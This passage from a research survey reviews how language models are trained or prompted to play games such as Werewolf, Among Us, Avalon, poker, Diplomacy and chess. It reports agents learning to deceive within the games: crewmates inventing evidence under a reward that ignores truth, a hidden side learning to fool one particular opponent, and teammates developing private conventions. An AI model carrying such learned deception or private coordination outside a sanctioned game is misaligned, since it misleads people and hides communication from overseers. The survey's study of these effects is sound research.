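4. Fine-tuning makes speeches from the better strategies more likely, and the next round allows one more group per role.

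CFR keeps a running total $R(a)$, called regret, of how much better the player would have done by choosing strategy $a$ instead of following its current mixture. It then plays each strategy in proportion to its positive regret:

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(0, R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \max(0, R(a'))}.$$

Regrets of 3, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. (The paper says that fine-tuning prefers speeches with lower regret. By this formula those would be the worse ones, so the wording is presumably a slip.)

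In one group of speeches from the first round, werewolves accidentally revealed their role. That group later disappeared, and werewolves began claiming to be the Seer and inventing results. Over the three rounds, the win rate against the third-round model rose from 54% to 73% as werewolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers. The lead over the 2023 system was only 4 points as werewolves and 2 as villagers, well within the margin of error.

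Most of the reward in LSPO also came from winning, but CFR only had to choose among a handful of strategies. That takes far less evidence than teaching a language model which of countless possible speeches are good.

### Judging each move separately

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, trained the language model itself and tried to avoid penalising good moves in lost games. They began with SFT on 331 games of nine-player Werewolf in which 17 experienced players wrote down their reasons. The model then played alongside a mixture of other models, and software labelled each of its actions as acceptable or not. Some labels came from rules of thumb, such as that poisoning a werewolf is good. A speech counted against its speaker if that player was then voted out, and GPT-4o checked speeches for contradictions with the facts of the game.

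The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), needs only these labels. Other preference methods need a better and a worse response to the same situation, which a game rarely provides because each situation comes up once.

In one of their comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with labels for individual actions had an average win rate of 54.5% against a common set of opponents. When the labels were based only on the game's result, with every action in a won game labelled good and every action in a lost game labelled bad, the win rate was 45.8%, lower than the 49.6% of the SFT model before any of this training. However, this method didn't compare several playthroughs of the same deal, as GRPO does, so an action could get a bad label just because the deal was hard.

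The rules of thumb also contain a lot of human knowledge about how to play Werewolf, and some will be wrong in particular cases. For example, a Seer may speak well and still be voted out. Even so, the 72-billion-parameter version won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced players.

### Rewarding messages that change beliefs

In the video game Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while a hidden imposter kills them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a text version with four crewmates and one imposter. A win gives almost no information about whether any one message helped, so the paper added two training signals.

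The first teaches listening. After each message, every crewmate has to predict the imposter, and training raises the probability of the right answer. The second rewards speaking. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter after a message, and $B_{t'}$ the same sum before it. The speaker's reward is

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}.$$

If three crewmates assign the real imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the speaker receives a reward of $1.6 - 0.9 = 0.7$. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that no later deduction cancels the reward, so the speaker keeps it even if the crew loses. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the message is true, and the crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter.

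Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as those trained with RL on wins and completed tasks alone. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The crewmates still won 51–56% of games against imposters trained to beat them.

In one run, Sarkar and colleagues applied RL without the listening signal to a model that could already identify imposters. The model soon lost this skill and went back to voting for everyone equally often. This is probably because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the reward depends only partly on their votes. Villagers in Werewolf have to eliminate the werewolves to win, so a win there is better evidence of good voting.

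Sarkar and colleagues also found that training all the crewmates together produced conventions that worked only among themselves. In some runs, the crewmates stayed silent during discussions, so only the imposter spoke, and they voted it out. They won nearly every game this way until the imposter adapted. Freezing one crewmate, so that it never learned the convention, solved the problem.

### Wins alone in six games

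Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a model could do without any of this help. They trained one player at a time in six games:

- Werewolf and One Night Werewolf, a shorter version with a single vote;
- Avalon, in which players approve teams for missions and hidden evil players try to make the missions fail;
- Secret Hitler, which is similar but uses elections and policies;
- Spyfall and Deception, in which players look for inconsistencies in answers or clues.

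The trained player's role changed from game to game, and fixed pretrained models controlled the other players. The trained player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably learn hidden-role games from win-or-loss rewards. The average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon and finished at 0.63 in Secret Hitler. It peaked at 0.88 in Werewolf but ended at 0.38, and it peaked at 0.75 in Deception but ended at 0.50. In One Night Werewolf, it finished about where it started.

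The swings themselves are weak evidence for that. Each point on the curve probably averages about eight games, since most of the peak and final figures are close to multiples of one-eighth. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the number. If it is right, a long run would contain a few peaks of 0.88 even if the model neither learned nor forgot anything, because a player with a constant 50% chance of winning would win at least seven games out of eight 3.5% of the time.

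A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence about why the reward is hard to learn from. They kept the player in one Avalon role throughout training, again rewarding only wins. Three of the four roles showed no steady progress, but the Assassin clearly improved. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win by naming the player who is Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. A large part of the Assassin's reward therefore depends on one guess. The trained Assassin wrote very little during the missions, mostly brief agreement, and left its main decision for the end. So a model can learn from wins when a single decision settles many of the games.

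### Rewards for reading and persuading

For the other roles, Zhang and colleagues designed rewards that more directly measured the skill they wanted. In the reading task, the model is given part of a game and predicts which side each player is on, or which players are werewolves. It is rewarded for accuracy, which no other player can affect. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Its Werewolf predictions improved most on later days, when there was more evidence.

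Other models improved too, but Zhang and colleagues call their published Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B a "placeholder". Early runs with that model used a reward that could favor finding more evil players at the expense of accuracy on good ones, and they had not yet finished a run with a simpler reward.

Two experiments tested persuasion. In One Night Werewolf, the trained player was a Minion, who knows the werewolf and wins with it. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player. Its success rate rose by 29 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B but only 2 with Qwen3-4B. In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained player's message, which shows fairly directly what the message changed. After training, the share of votes that ended the way the player wanted was 11–21 percentage points higher across five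 models.

Finally, they trained every player on one side of full games with a combined reward:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{influence}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{events}} - \text{penalties}.$$

The penalties were for badly formatted answers and for illegally revealing secret information. Winning wasn't part of the reward, but the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In 100 games against each of nine different models playing the werewolves, the nine-player version won between 72% and 96%.

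These gains are much larger than those from rewarding wins, but the reward wasn't the only change. The trained model now controlled a whole side instead of one player. It also had to state its beliefs about roles as it played. In a separate test without any training, prompts that asked for such beliefs and for a plan to influence others raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 34%. (Asking only for the plan lowered it to 12%, perhaps because the model then argued harder for bad guesses.)

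The $R_{\text{events}}$ term also rewards events such as voting out an opponent, which in Werewolf is most of what villagers have to do to win. A fair comparison would keep the same whole-side training but use wins as the reward. Zhang and colleagues say they tried this in preliminary runs and found it unstable, but they give no results from those runs.

Blinded ratings of complete games also favoured the trained model, by 2.52 to 1.43 on a five-point scale. The paper attributes all 178 ratings to invited people, but it also describes a check for overlap between one opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, and a "scalable evaluator". This suggests that a language model supplied most of the ratings, so they may not show what people thought of the games.

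### A better result from the same kind of reward

He and colleagues trained on Werewolf and two word games. In Undercover, two players have a different secret word from everyone else, and in Insider, one player secretly knows the word the group is trying to guess. They held out Spyfall, Chameleon (in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to blend in) and Resistance, a relative of Avalon.

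Before RL, the model was trained with SFT on turns from games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B had won. During RL, it played one seat, with frozen copies of the SFT model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B playing the other side. Each update used 36 deals, 12 from each game, with eight rollouts per deal. In the tests, the trained model played every seat on its team.

| Qwen3-4B against Gemma-3-27B | Training games | Held-out games |
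|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 39% |
| Strategy playbook in the prompt | 42% | 43% |
| SFT | 57% | 40% |
| SFT, then RL | 81% | 54% |

He and colleagues found that neither the playbook nor SFT improved results on held-out games by more than chance could explain. RL did, though the gain was much smaller than on the training games. After RL, models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters also reached 81–82% on the training games and gained 4 and 7 points, respectively, on the held-out games.

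The majority side (the villagers or their equivalent) learned to vote better, even though votes were not rewarded directly. The share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after SFT to 82% after RL in the training games, and from 47% to 64% in the held-out games. Seers in Werewolf more often announced what they had learned. In 37 of 60 test games, all the villagers voted for a werewolf on the first day, compared with 15 before RL. The villagers won 36 of those 37 games.

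Players can vote better without getting better at deduction. In one game, the Seer complained that two players were pushing the group to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the complaint word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name, and all four voted out a werewolf. After RL, 43% of the model's speeches were near-copies of an earlier one, up from 19%. Repeating a trusted player is a good way to coordinate votes, and a reward for winning gives no extra credit for original reasoning.

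### One seat, one team or both teams

He and colleagues also tried training the model in every seat on one team, and in self-play, where it played on both teams. All three methods reached about 68% on the training games within 60 updates. The self-play model did so without playing against Gemma, the opponent in the test.

After that, their results differed. Self-play collapsed near update 90, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit, and restarting didn't help. Whole-team training reached 80% on the training games, as good as single-seat training, but stayed near 47% on the held-out games.

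The evidence that single-seat training is more stable than self-play is good, because all twelve single-seat runs finished without collapsing. The evidence that it generalises better than whole-team training is weaker. When He and colleagues repeated the main single-seat run, it again scored 81% on the training games but only 38% on the held-out ones after 180 updates. Whole-team training scored 47% on the held-out games, which is between the two single-seat results.

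If frozen teammates do help, it may be because the model has to keep writing messages they understand, instead of developing a private code as a team that learns together can. Sarkar and colleagues found this in Among Us.

In SPIRAL, by contrast, self-play beat training against fixed opponents, which Liu and colleagues attributed to models learning to exploit a fixed opponent's static strategy. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in mathematics scores, while He and colleagues measured wins, mostly against the same opponent used in training. The model and Gemma were also fairly evenly matched after SFT, so training began with plenty of wins and losses to learn from.

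In fact, He and colleagues found some of the exploitation that Liu and colleagues describe. They tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met:

| Win rate over all six games | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma | 44% | 61% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 38% | 38% |

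The majority side gained as much against the new opponent as against the old one. The hidden side's improvement disappeared, so it had apparently learned to deceive Gemma specifically. This makes sense if coordinating votes depends mostly on one's own teammates, who were the same in both tests, while deception depends on the players being deceived.

### Too much training

Between 180 and 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the training games but fell from 54% to 45% on the held-out games. Most of the drop came from games in which the model played a hidden role. As spies in Resistance, it won 27 of 60 games, down from 52, and sabotaged 60% of its missions, down from 98%. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, which the model did 92% of the time after 180 updates but only 37% of the time after 240. In one game it said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed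 "moo", which was its own earlier clue.

He and colleagues chose the 180-update version because it did best on the held-out games, so the 54% is partly a result of that selection. They acknowledge that it would have been better to choose the version using a separate set of games. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update and no such selection, give a more typical figure. After 240 updates, these runs averaged 75% on the training games and 46% (range 41–51%) on the held-out ones. All ten finished above the SFT model's 40%. Some transfer to new games therefore seems real, but about 6 points is a better estimate of the gain than 14.

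### What could explain the disagreement

| | Zhang and colleagues, wins only | He and colleagues, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not named for these runs; 4–14 billion parameters in the study | Qwen3-4B |
| Fine-tuning before RL | None described | SFT on winners' turns |
| Trained seats | One | One |
| Teammates | Fixed pretrained models | Frozen SFT copies |
| Opponents | Fixed pretrained models | Gemma-3-27B |
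| Rollouts per deal | Not stated | 8 |
| Games per update | Not stated | 288 |
| Reward | 1 for a win, 0 otherwise | Positive for a win, negative for a loss, with a penalty for unreadable answers |
| Main measure | Reward during training | Win rate on fixed test deals, with the trained model in every seat on its team |

Both studies used GRPO with a KL penalty, trained a single seat and kept the other players fixed, so none of these choices can explain the difference between their results. Their different reward values for wins and losses don't explain it either, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

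The rest is inference, since neither study varied these factors one at a time. The way each study measured win rate probably matters a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, one trained player sat among untrained ones, so even a large improvement in its play could move the win rate only a little. The study by He and colleagues trained one seat but tested a full team. If each of four villagers independently added 5 percentage points to the team's chance of winning, a test with one trained villager would show a gain of 5 points, and a test with all four trained would show a gain of about 20.

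The amount of play is the other strong candidate. Suppose a certain kind of speech raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and the player uses it in half of its games. That difference would be two standard errors above zero after about 1,600 games. He and colleagues played 96 games of Werewolf per update, so they would reach that total in 17 updates. Zhang and colleagues would need 200 updates, if the guess that they played eight games per update is right.

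Starting with SFT could help by teaching the model to give valid answers and by giving the trained player teammates who may respond sensibly to a good argument. SFT probably isn't needed just to produce some wins, because at Avalon's starting win rate of 23%, a group of eight rollouts would consist entirely of losses only 12% of the time. However, some roles may win much less often than that average, and He and colleagues didn't try RL without SFT.

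How each study formed its groups could also matter. He and colleagues compared eight playthroughs of the same deal. Zhang and colleagues say their groups came from the same "or comparable" conditions. If a group mixed easy and hard roles, some of the advantage would reflect the role rather than how well the model played, as in SPIRAL without its role baselines.

The two studies also trained on wins in different games, with only Werewolf in common. Avalon takes more decisions to finish than the word games do, and the more decisions a game takes, the less reliably a win or loss shows whether each one was good. This is consistent with the Assassin's success, because one decision matters most in that role.

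The two findings are probably compatible. Rewarding only wins can teach a model to play hidden-role games better, at least when votes largely decide the result and the model can play tens of thousands of games. Rewards for identifying roles or changing votes give feedback on particular decisions, so they should require fewer games, but the designer has to know which skills matter. To measure how many fewer, researchers would have to train the same SFT model with each reward for the same number of games and test both versions as full teams.

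## Playing without training: prompts, playbooks and code

Training a model on tens of thousands of games is expensive, and people outside the leading companies usually can't change the weights of the strongest models. They can still build a scaffold around these models. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but any text $c$ that the scaffold adds to the prompt changes the model's policy from $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$. Code outside the model can also restrict which of its moves reach the game.

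Because the weights don't change, the model keeps nothing from one game to the next unless the scaffold stores it. The model also has to process the added text again at every move.

### Changing the instructions

In Diplomacy, a unit that holds stays where it is. This may protect a province but never captures one. With Duffy and colleagues' original prompts, Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. They rewrote the instructions three times, each time pushing harder for attack:

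| Prompt | Main change | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Little strategic instruction | 58.9% |
| First rewrite | A list of priorities, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Second rewrite | The argument that even failed attacks force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Third rewrite | The slogan "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and a demand to name the centers to capture | 24.1% |

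Whole games take too long for this kind of trial and error, so Duffy and colleagues replayed single important turns 30 to 120 times. This used about one-eightieth as many tokens as playing the same number of full games. The attacks became more frequent and more effective, with a larger share of move orders succeeding after each rewrite.

The slogan in the third prompt is false, because a player sometimes has to hold to keep a center. It worked because the model held far too often, so an exaggerated instruction brought it closer to the right balance. A model that already attacked enough would probably play worse with the same prompt. Some of the original holds may not have been the model's choices, since the software orders a unit to hold when it can't get a valid answer from the model.

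### Looking up advice for each position

A fixed instruction is less useful in poker, where the same pair of kings can call for a large bet or a fold, depending on the shared cards and the earlier betting. Li and colleagues built PokerSkill to give the model different advice at each decision:

1. A program labels the situation. It sorts the player's cards into one of 23 classes and the betting so far into one of about 60 patterns. It also labels the shared cards, the player's position and the size of the stacks relative to the pot.
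2. The program uses these labels to pick the relevant entries from a library of advice that experienced poker players wrote, and puts only those entries in the prompt.
3. It works out which actions are reasonable and lists them.
4. The language model chooses an action and a bet size, and the program checks that the choice is legal.

The third step relies on a budget for betting and another for calling. Let $B(h,c)$ be the starting budget for a hand of class $h$ in context $c$, and let $w(a_t)$ be the cost of each earlier bet, which is higher for larger bets. The remaining budget is

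$$B_{\text{rem}} = B(h,c) - \sum_t w(a_t).$$

For example, a player who has paired the highest shared card and also holds an ace usually starts with a betting budget of 3. If the first bet uses 0.6 and the second 0.8, 1.6 remains, and the player may bet again. If four shared cards are of one suit and the player has none of that suit, the starting budget falls by 3.5 to below zero, and the player should stop betting.

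Li and colleagues tested PokerSkill against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium, over at least 5,000 hands per model. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For scale, a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
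| No language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

The paper calls the margins standard errors in one place and 95% confidence intervals in another. If they are confidence intervals, all three improvements are larger than chance would easily explain. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are still a little over two standard errors, but the one for Opus 4.7 is only 1.2.

All three models still lost, but by less than Slumbot, the older poker program that SpinGPT played. Slumbot lost 194 ± 41 per hand to GTO Wizard in a separate test. However, GPT-5.5 was expensive to use, at about 30 cents per hand, or $1,500 for 5,000 hands.

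### Do models know poker but apply it badly?

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results with an ordinary prompt to what they call the decision-binding problem. A model can explain pot odds, bluffing and position when asked about each separately. During a hand, these ideas often favor different actions, and Li and colleagues argue that the model often follows the wrong one. An ace with no pair, for example, is good enough to call a likely bluff after some betting sequences and worthless after others. On this account, PokerSkill helps by selecting the right principle, which the model already knows how to apply.

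The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. In the version without a language model, the program always took the first action on its list. It lost no more than GPT-5.5 did with an ordinary prompt, and 72 less per hand than Opus 4.6. So the library itself contains a lot of poker knowledge, and a model that knew little about poker might also improve by following it. PokerSkill also corrects simpler errors, because the program tells the model what hand it has. That would have prevented Opus 4.6 from mistaking three fours for a hand with no pair.

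The model does contribute something, since GPT-5.5 with the library lost 75 less per hand than the library alone. But in some positions, the scaffold leaves it little to decide. In one published hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs, and the shared cards were a seven, a six and a jack. The rules allowed it to check or bet any amount from 1 to 191 big blinds. PokerSkill listed only one reasonable option, a bet of a quarter of the pot, and GPT-5.5 bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18.

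Two further experiments would test the diagnosis more directly. One would give the model only the labels, to measure how much of the benefit comes from reading the situation correctly. The other would give it the entire library at every decision. If choosing the right principle is the main difficulty, the model should play much worse with the entire library than with only the relevant parts.

Li and colleagues also suggest that more reasoning may make the problem worse, because GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-5.3 with an ordinary prompt (178 ± 37 versus 160 ± 30). The difference could easily be due to chance.

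Some mistakes remained even with the scaffold. The models often chose poor bet sizes, and the advice was sometimes wrong for hands on the border between two classes. The budget also doesn't account for later bets, so a player could bet twice and then have too little left to call a raise.

### Letting the model write the rule checker

PokerSkill's library took expert labour to build and is useless for any other game. A model can do this work itself, at least for the rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) started from the finding that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition. If an illegal move forfeits the game, a model that makes one on just 5% of its turns would get through a 40-move game only 13% of the time.

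Their method has Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks moves:

1. The model writes two functions in Python. One proposes moves, and the other predicts whether a given move is legal.
2. The code plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, until it makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. The model reads up to five of the failures, along with the error messages, and rewrites the code.
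4. A search procedure picks which version to improve next. It favours versions that make more legal moves but sometimes tries less successful ones.

Lou and colleagues removed lists of legal moves from the game text so the model couldn't copy them. The programs needed an average of 14.5 rounds of rewriting, though the one for chess took 64. The finished programs made no illegal moves in test runs of 145 games and game variants.

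During play, the language model still chooses each move. The code checks whether the move is legal and, if it isn't, prompts the model to choose again. Over 16 two-player games with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It also won 64.8% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the checker.

The checker doesn't help with strategy, so these wins don't mean that the smaller model planned better. Gemini 2.5 Pro played without a checker and could still lose by breaking the rules. A match in which both models had a checker would show how much of the lead came from avoiding forfeits.

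Lou and colleagues then had the model write code that plays the whole game, with no language model involved during play. This time, the search scored each program as

$$H = 0.5 + 0.5r,$$

where $r$ is the reward at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. Any illegal move made the score zero. Across 16 one-player games, the resulting programs averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 using a high level of reasoning. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, so that difference is uncertain. The difference in cost is clearer, because the programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

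Programs for one-player games are easier to write because good play doesn't depend on an opponent. Lou and colleagues also left out games in which players talk freely, such as Mafia, which is closely related to Werewolf. In these games, code can check whether a vote is legal but not whether an accusation is persuasive.

### Playbooks and memories

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents SPaRTan, a method for games of persuasion. A model plays ten games against itself, reads the records and results, and writes a strategy playbook in the first person. The playbook then appears at the start of the model's prompt whenever it plays.

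They tested the method with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B in Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. One side had the playbook, and the other side was the same model without it. Each condition used 60 deals per game for each side. They converted win rates to changes in Elo. If a side wins a share $p$ of its games with the playbook and $q$ without it, its rating changes by

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}.$$

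GPT-5-mini's werewolves, for example, went from winning 37% of games to 67%, a gain of about 215 points.

That was by far the largest improvement. GPT-5-mini gained 51 points on average across both sides of all three games, with a 95% interval of 16 to 90, but hardly improved in Spyfall or Resistance. Qwen3-32B gained 22 points, which could be chance. Neither playbooks based on several games at once nor playbooks written from other games brought a clear gain.

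More experience didn't help either. When GPT-5-mini played another ten games with its playbook and wrote a new one, its werewolves' win rate fell from 67% to 47%, and the rate reached only 50–55% after two further rounds. Each figure is rough because it comes from only 60 games, but together they don't show the steady improvement that reinforcement learning can produce. The test opponents were the same model that had played in the recorded games, so the first playbook may have worked partly by exploiting that model's habits.

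Bad advice can hurt more than good advice helps. For comparison, He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini write a playbook from the rules alone and revise it twice without playing. The playbook lowered the model's rating by 157 points. In Werewolf, it recommended test votes, such as "I'll vote X now to see who defends them." Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes for a werewolf, down from 68%. In Resistance, the playbook told spies to sabotage every mission that both of them were on. Two sabotages on one mission reveal that both spies took part, and the spies won 2% of their games. Playing ten games would probably have exposed both mistakes.

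A scaffold can also carry notes from one game to the next. In Reflexion, the model writes a lesson each time it loses and takes the last three lessons into its next game. GPT-5-mini gained 19 points this way and Qwen3-32B gained 9, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. *Poker Arena* (2026) tested a longer memory, with separate notes on the current hand, the current session and earlier sessions. Keeping notes between sessions helped some of its seven models and hurt others.

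Playbooks also look weak beside training, which improved Qwen3-4B's play in hidden-role games far more than a playbook did.

### How prompted frontier models rank

Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Game Arena gives the broadest current comparison of frontier models that play with a standard prompt. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models on 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess and poker. Each game counts equally towards the combined Elo rating. The top five are:

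| Model | Combined Elo |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon means an expected score of about 59% when the two play each other. The poker results stop on October 8, 2026 and cover 28 of the models, while those for the other games run to November 11, so the ratings of the newest models may not include any poker.

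A combined rating can also hide large differences between games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings in an earlier version of the ranking. But GPT-5.6 Sol won their poker matches 118–82, and Opus 5 did better in every board game except chess.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for chess, poker and Werewolf, using models available in February 2026. In chess, each model saw the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and it lost after four invalid attempts at one move. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. They played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removed much of the luck.

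| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The chess ratings only compare these models with each other, because the scale sets the weakest model at zero. The poker figures are winnings against the other models, so they can't be compared with losses to GTO Wizard.

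Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, probably in part because it was too cautious. It chose to put money in the pot in 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and two-player poker usually rewards playing most hands. Playing many hands isn't enough to win, though, since GPT-5 mini chose to put money in the pot in 90% of hands and lost more than any other model.

In Werewolf, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places, as they had when Kelly announced the first results in February. Both did well in every role, while GPT-5 mini came last and did badly in all of them.

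These results already describe old models. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 now rank 23rd and 24th in the combined list. That list doesn't include Werewolf, so there is no equally recent ranking for hidden-role play. In November 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) described models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated hidden-role game. The evil players carried out secret plans together and improvised bluffs, though Patel also found limits in their long-term strategy.

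### Has imitation moved into the prompt?

Li and colleagues describe PokerSkill as needing no training and no solver, but "solver-free" means only that no solver runs during play. The experts who wrote the library had spent years studying the theory that solvers produce. The library's tables for the first betting round cover 12 situations and list how often to raise, call or fold each hand.

PokerBench used fine-tuning to put solver decisions into a model's weights. In PokerSkill, similar knowledge passes from solvers to human experts, then into written rules that go in the prompt. The player still depends on copying experts, and the version without a language model copies them quite mechanically. But this isn't imitation learning in the usual sense, because no policy is trained to reproduce recorded moves.

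Storing expert knowledge as rules has practical advantages over fine-tuning on examples. People can read a rule and correct it. A rule also applies to every position that meets its conditions, including positions that no recorded game contains. PokerSkill could, for example, include an entry on how to answer the donk bets that the Llama model fine-tuned on PokerBench handled badly.

Rules also have gaps. PokerSkill's tables for the first betting round assume stacks of 200 big blinds, the size used in the test against GTO Wizard. PokerSkill could do badly with small stacks, as SpinGPT at first did with large ones.

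The test also can't show whether PokerSkill bluffs at the right frequencies. When an equilibrium strategy mixes several actions, each does equally well against an equilibrium opponent, so a player who mixes them in the wrong proportions loses nothing extra against that opponent. GTO Wizard aims for equilibrium play, so PokerSkill could lose only slightly to it and still be easy to beat for an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

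SPaRTan and AutoHarness depend much less on experts, because their advice and code come from games that the model or its programs have played. This makes them closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation. In the version of AutoHarness that writes a complete player, the reward at the end of each game influences which programs the search keeps improving, but the model's weights do not change.

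Even a model with an ordinary prompt imitates expert play to some extent, though, because its pretraining text includes strategy books and forum discussions. Li and colleagues note that for poker it also includes solver analysis. Researchers could still measure how much the added expert knowledge contributes by having a model write a poker library from records of its own games, then comparing that library with PokerSkill's, using the same model and opponent.

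## How trained and prompted players compare

When a trained player beats a prompted one, training may not be the reason. The winner may have started from a better model, or practised against the opponent it met in the test. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to hold six other things fixed:

- the base model, since a stronger one usually plays better before anyone trains it;
- the opponents, and whether either player has practised against them;
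- the information each player gets, such as a list of legal moves;
- the deals and seats, because luck can hide a real difference in skill;
- the inference budget, meaning how much the model may write and how often the software may call it for each move;
- the human expertise that goes into the data, rewards, prompts or code.

Plomecka and colleagues control for luck by playing the same random seed twice with the models' positions swapped. They also count a model with a changed prompt or parser as a new entrant. Common comparisons control less than this:

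| Comparison | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|
| A small trained model against a large prompted one | Base model and inference budget |
| One model before and after training | The untrained version may lose by breaking rules, which a move checker could have prevented |
| A trained model against its training opponent | Practice against that opponent |
| A model with a scaffold against a plain one | Human expertise and extra tokens; in AutoHarness, also a move checker that the larger model lacked |
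| A new program against part of an older one, such as DipLLM against Cicero without search | The strength of the complete older program |

A test by He and colleagues compared a playbook, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same small model. It came closest to a matched comparison, but the reinforcement learning version had trained at length against the opponent used in the test.

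### The MindGames contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, compared many more players. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report that 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and the player with more units on most of the fields wins the round;
- a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk and then choose whether to cooperate with each opponent;
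- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick out several words on a board;
- Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf.

The first three games counted towards one ranking and Secret Mafia had its own. Each ranking had a division for open-weight models of up to about 9 billion parameters and an unlimited division open to any model. For the final stage, the organisers reset all the ratings. They used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The table gives the top three teams, their methods and their scores.

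| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games, small models | In2AI: RL (34.2) | STARS: code written during play (26.8) | RLGaming: SFT (25.8) |
| Three games, unlimited | In2AI: RL (38.0) | RLGaming: prompted GPT-5 (37.1) | Odyssean: prompted GPT-5 (34.2) |
| Secret Mafia, small models | RLGaming: SFT and memory (27.2) | Tungsten: prompts (23.8) | Odyssean: SFT (18.4) |
| Secret Mafia, unlimited | Phoebus: scaffold (13.9) | CerebrAI: scaffold (7.8) | RLGaming: scaffold (3.2) |

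Four of the six leading small entries used fine-tuning, while five of the six leading unlimited entries did not. The teams chose their own methods, and an 8-billion-parameter model is much easier to fine-tune than GPT-5, so this difference doesn't show that training stops helping in larger models.

In2AI's result is the most surprising, because its trained Qwen3-8B finished ahead of GPT-5. The team designed the rewards carefully. In Colonel Blotto, for example, the reward depended on the share of rounds won, not just on who won the match. Training also skipped moves whose effects never became visible, such as a Codenames clue that the teammate failed to act on. The model trained against other models instead of using self-play. It first played gpt-oss-120b, prompted to behave in several styles, and later also faced stronger models, including GPT-5.

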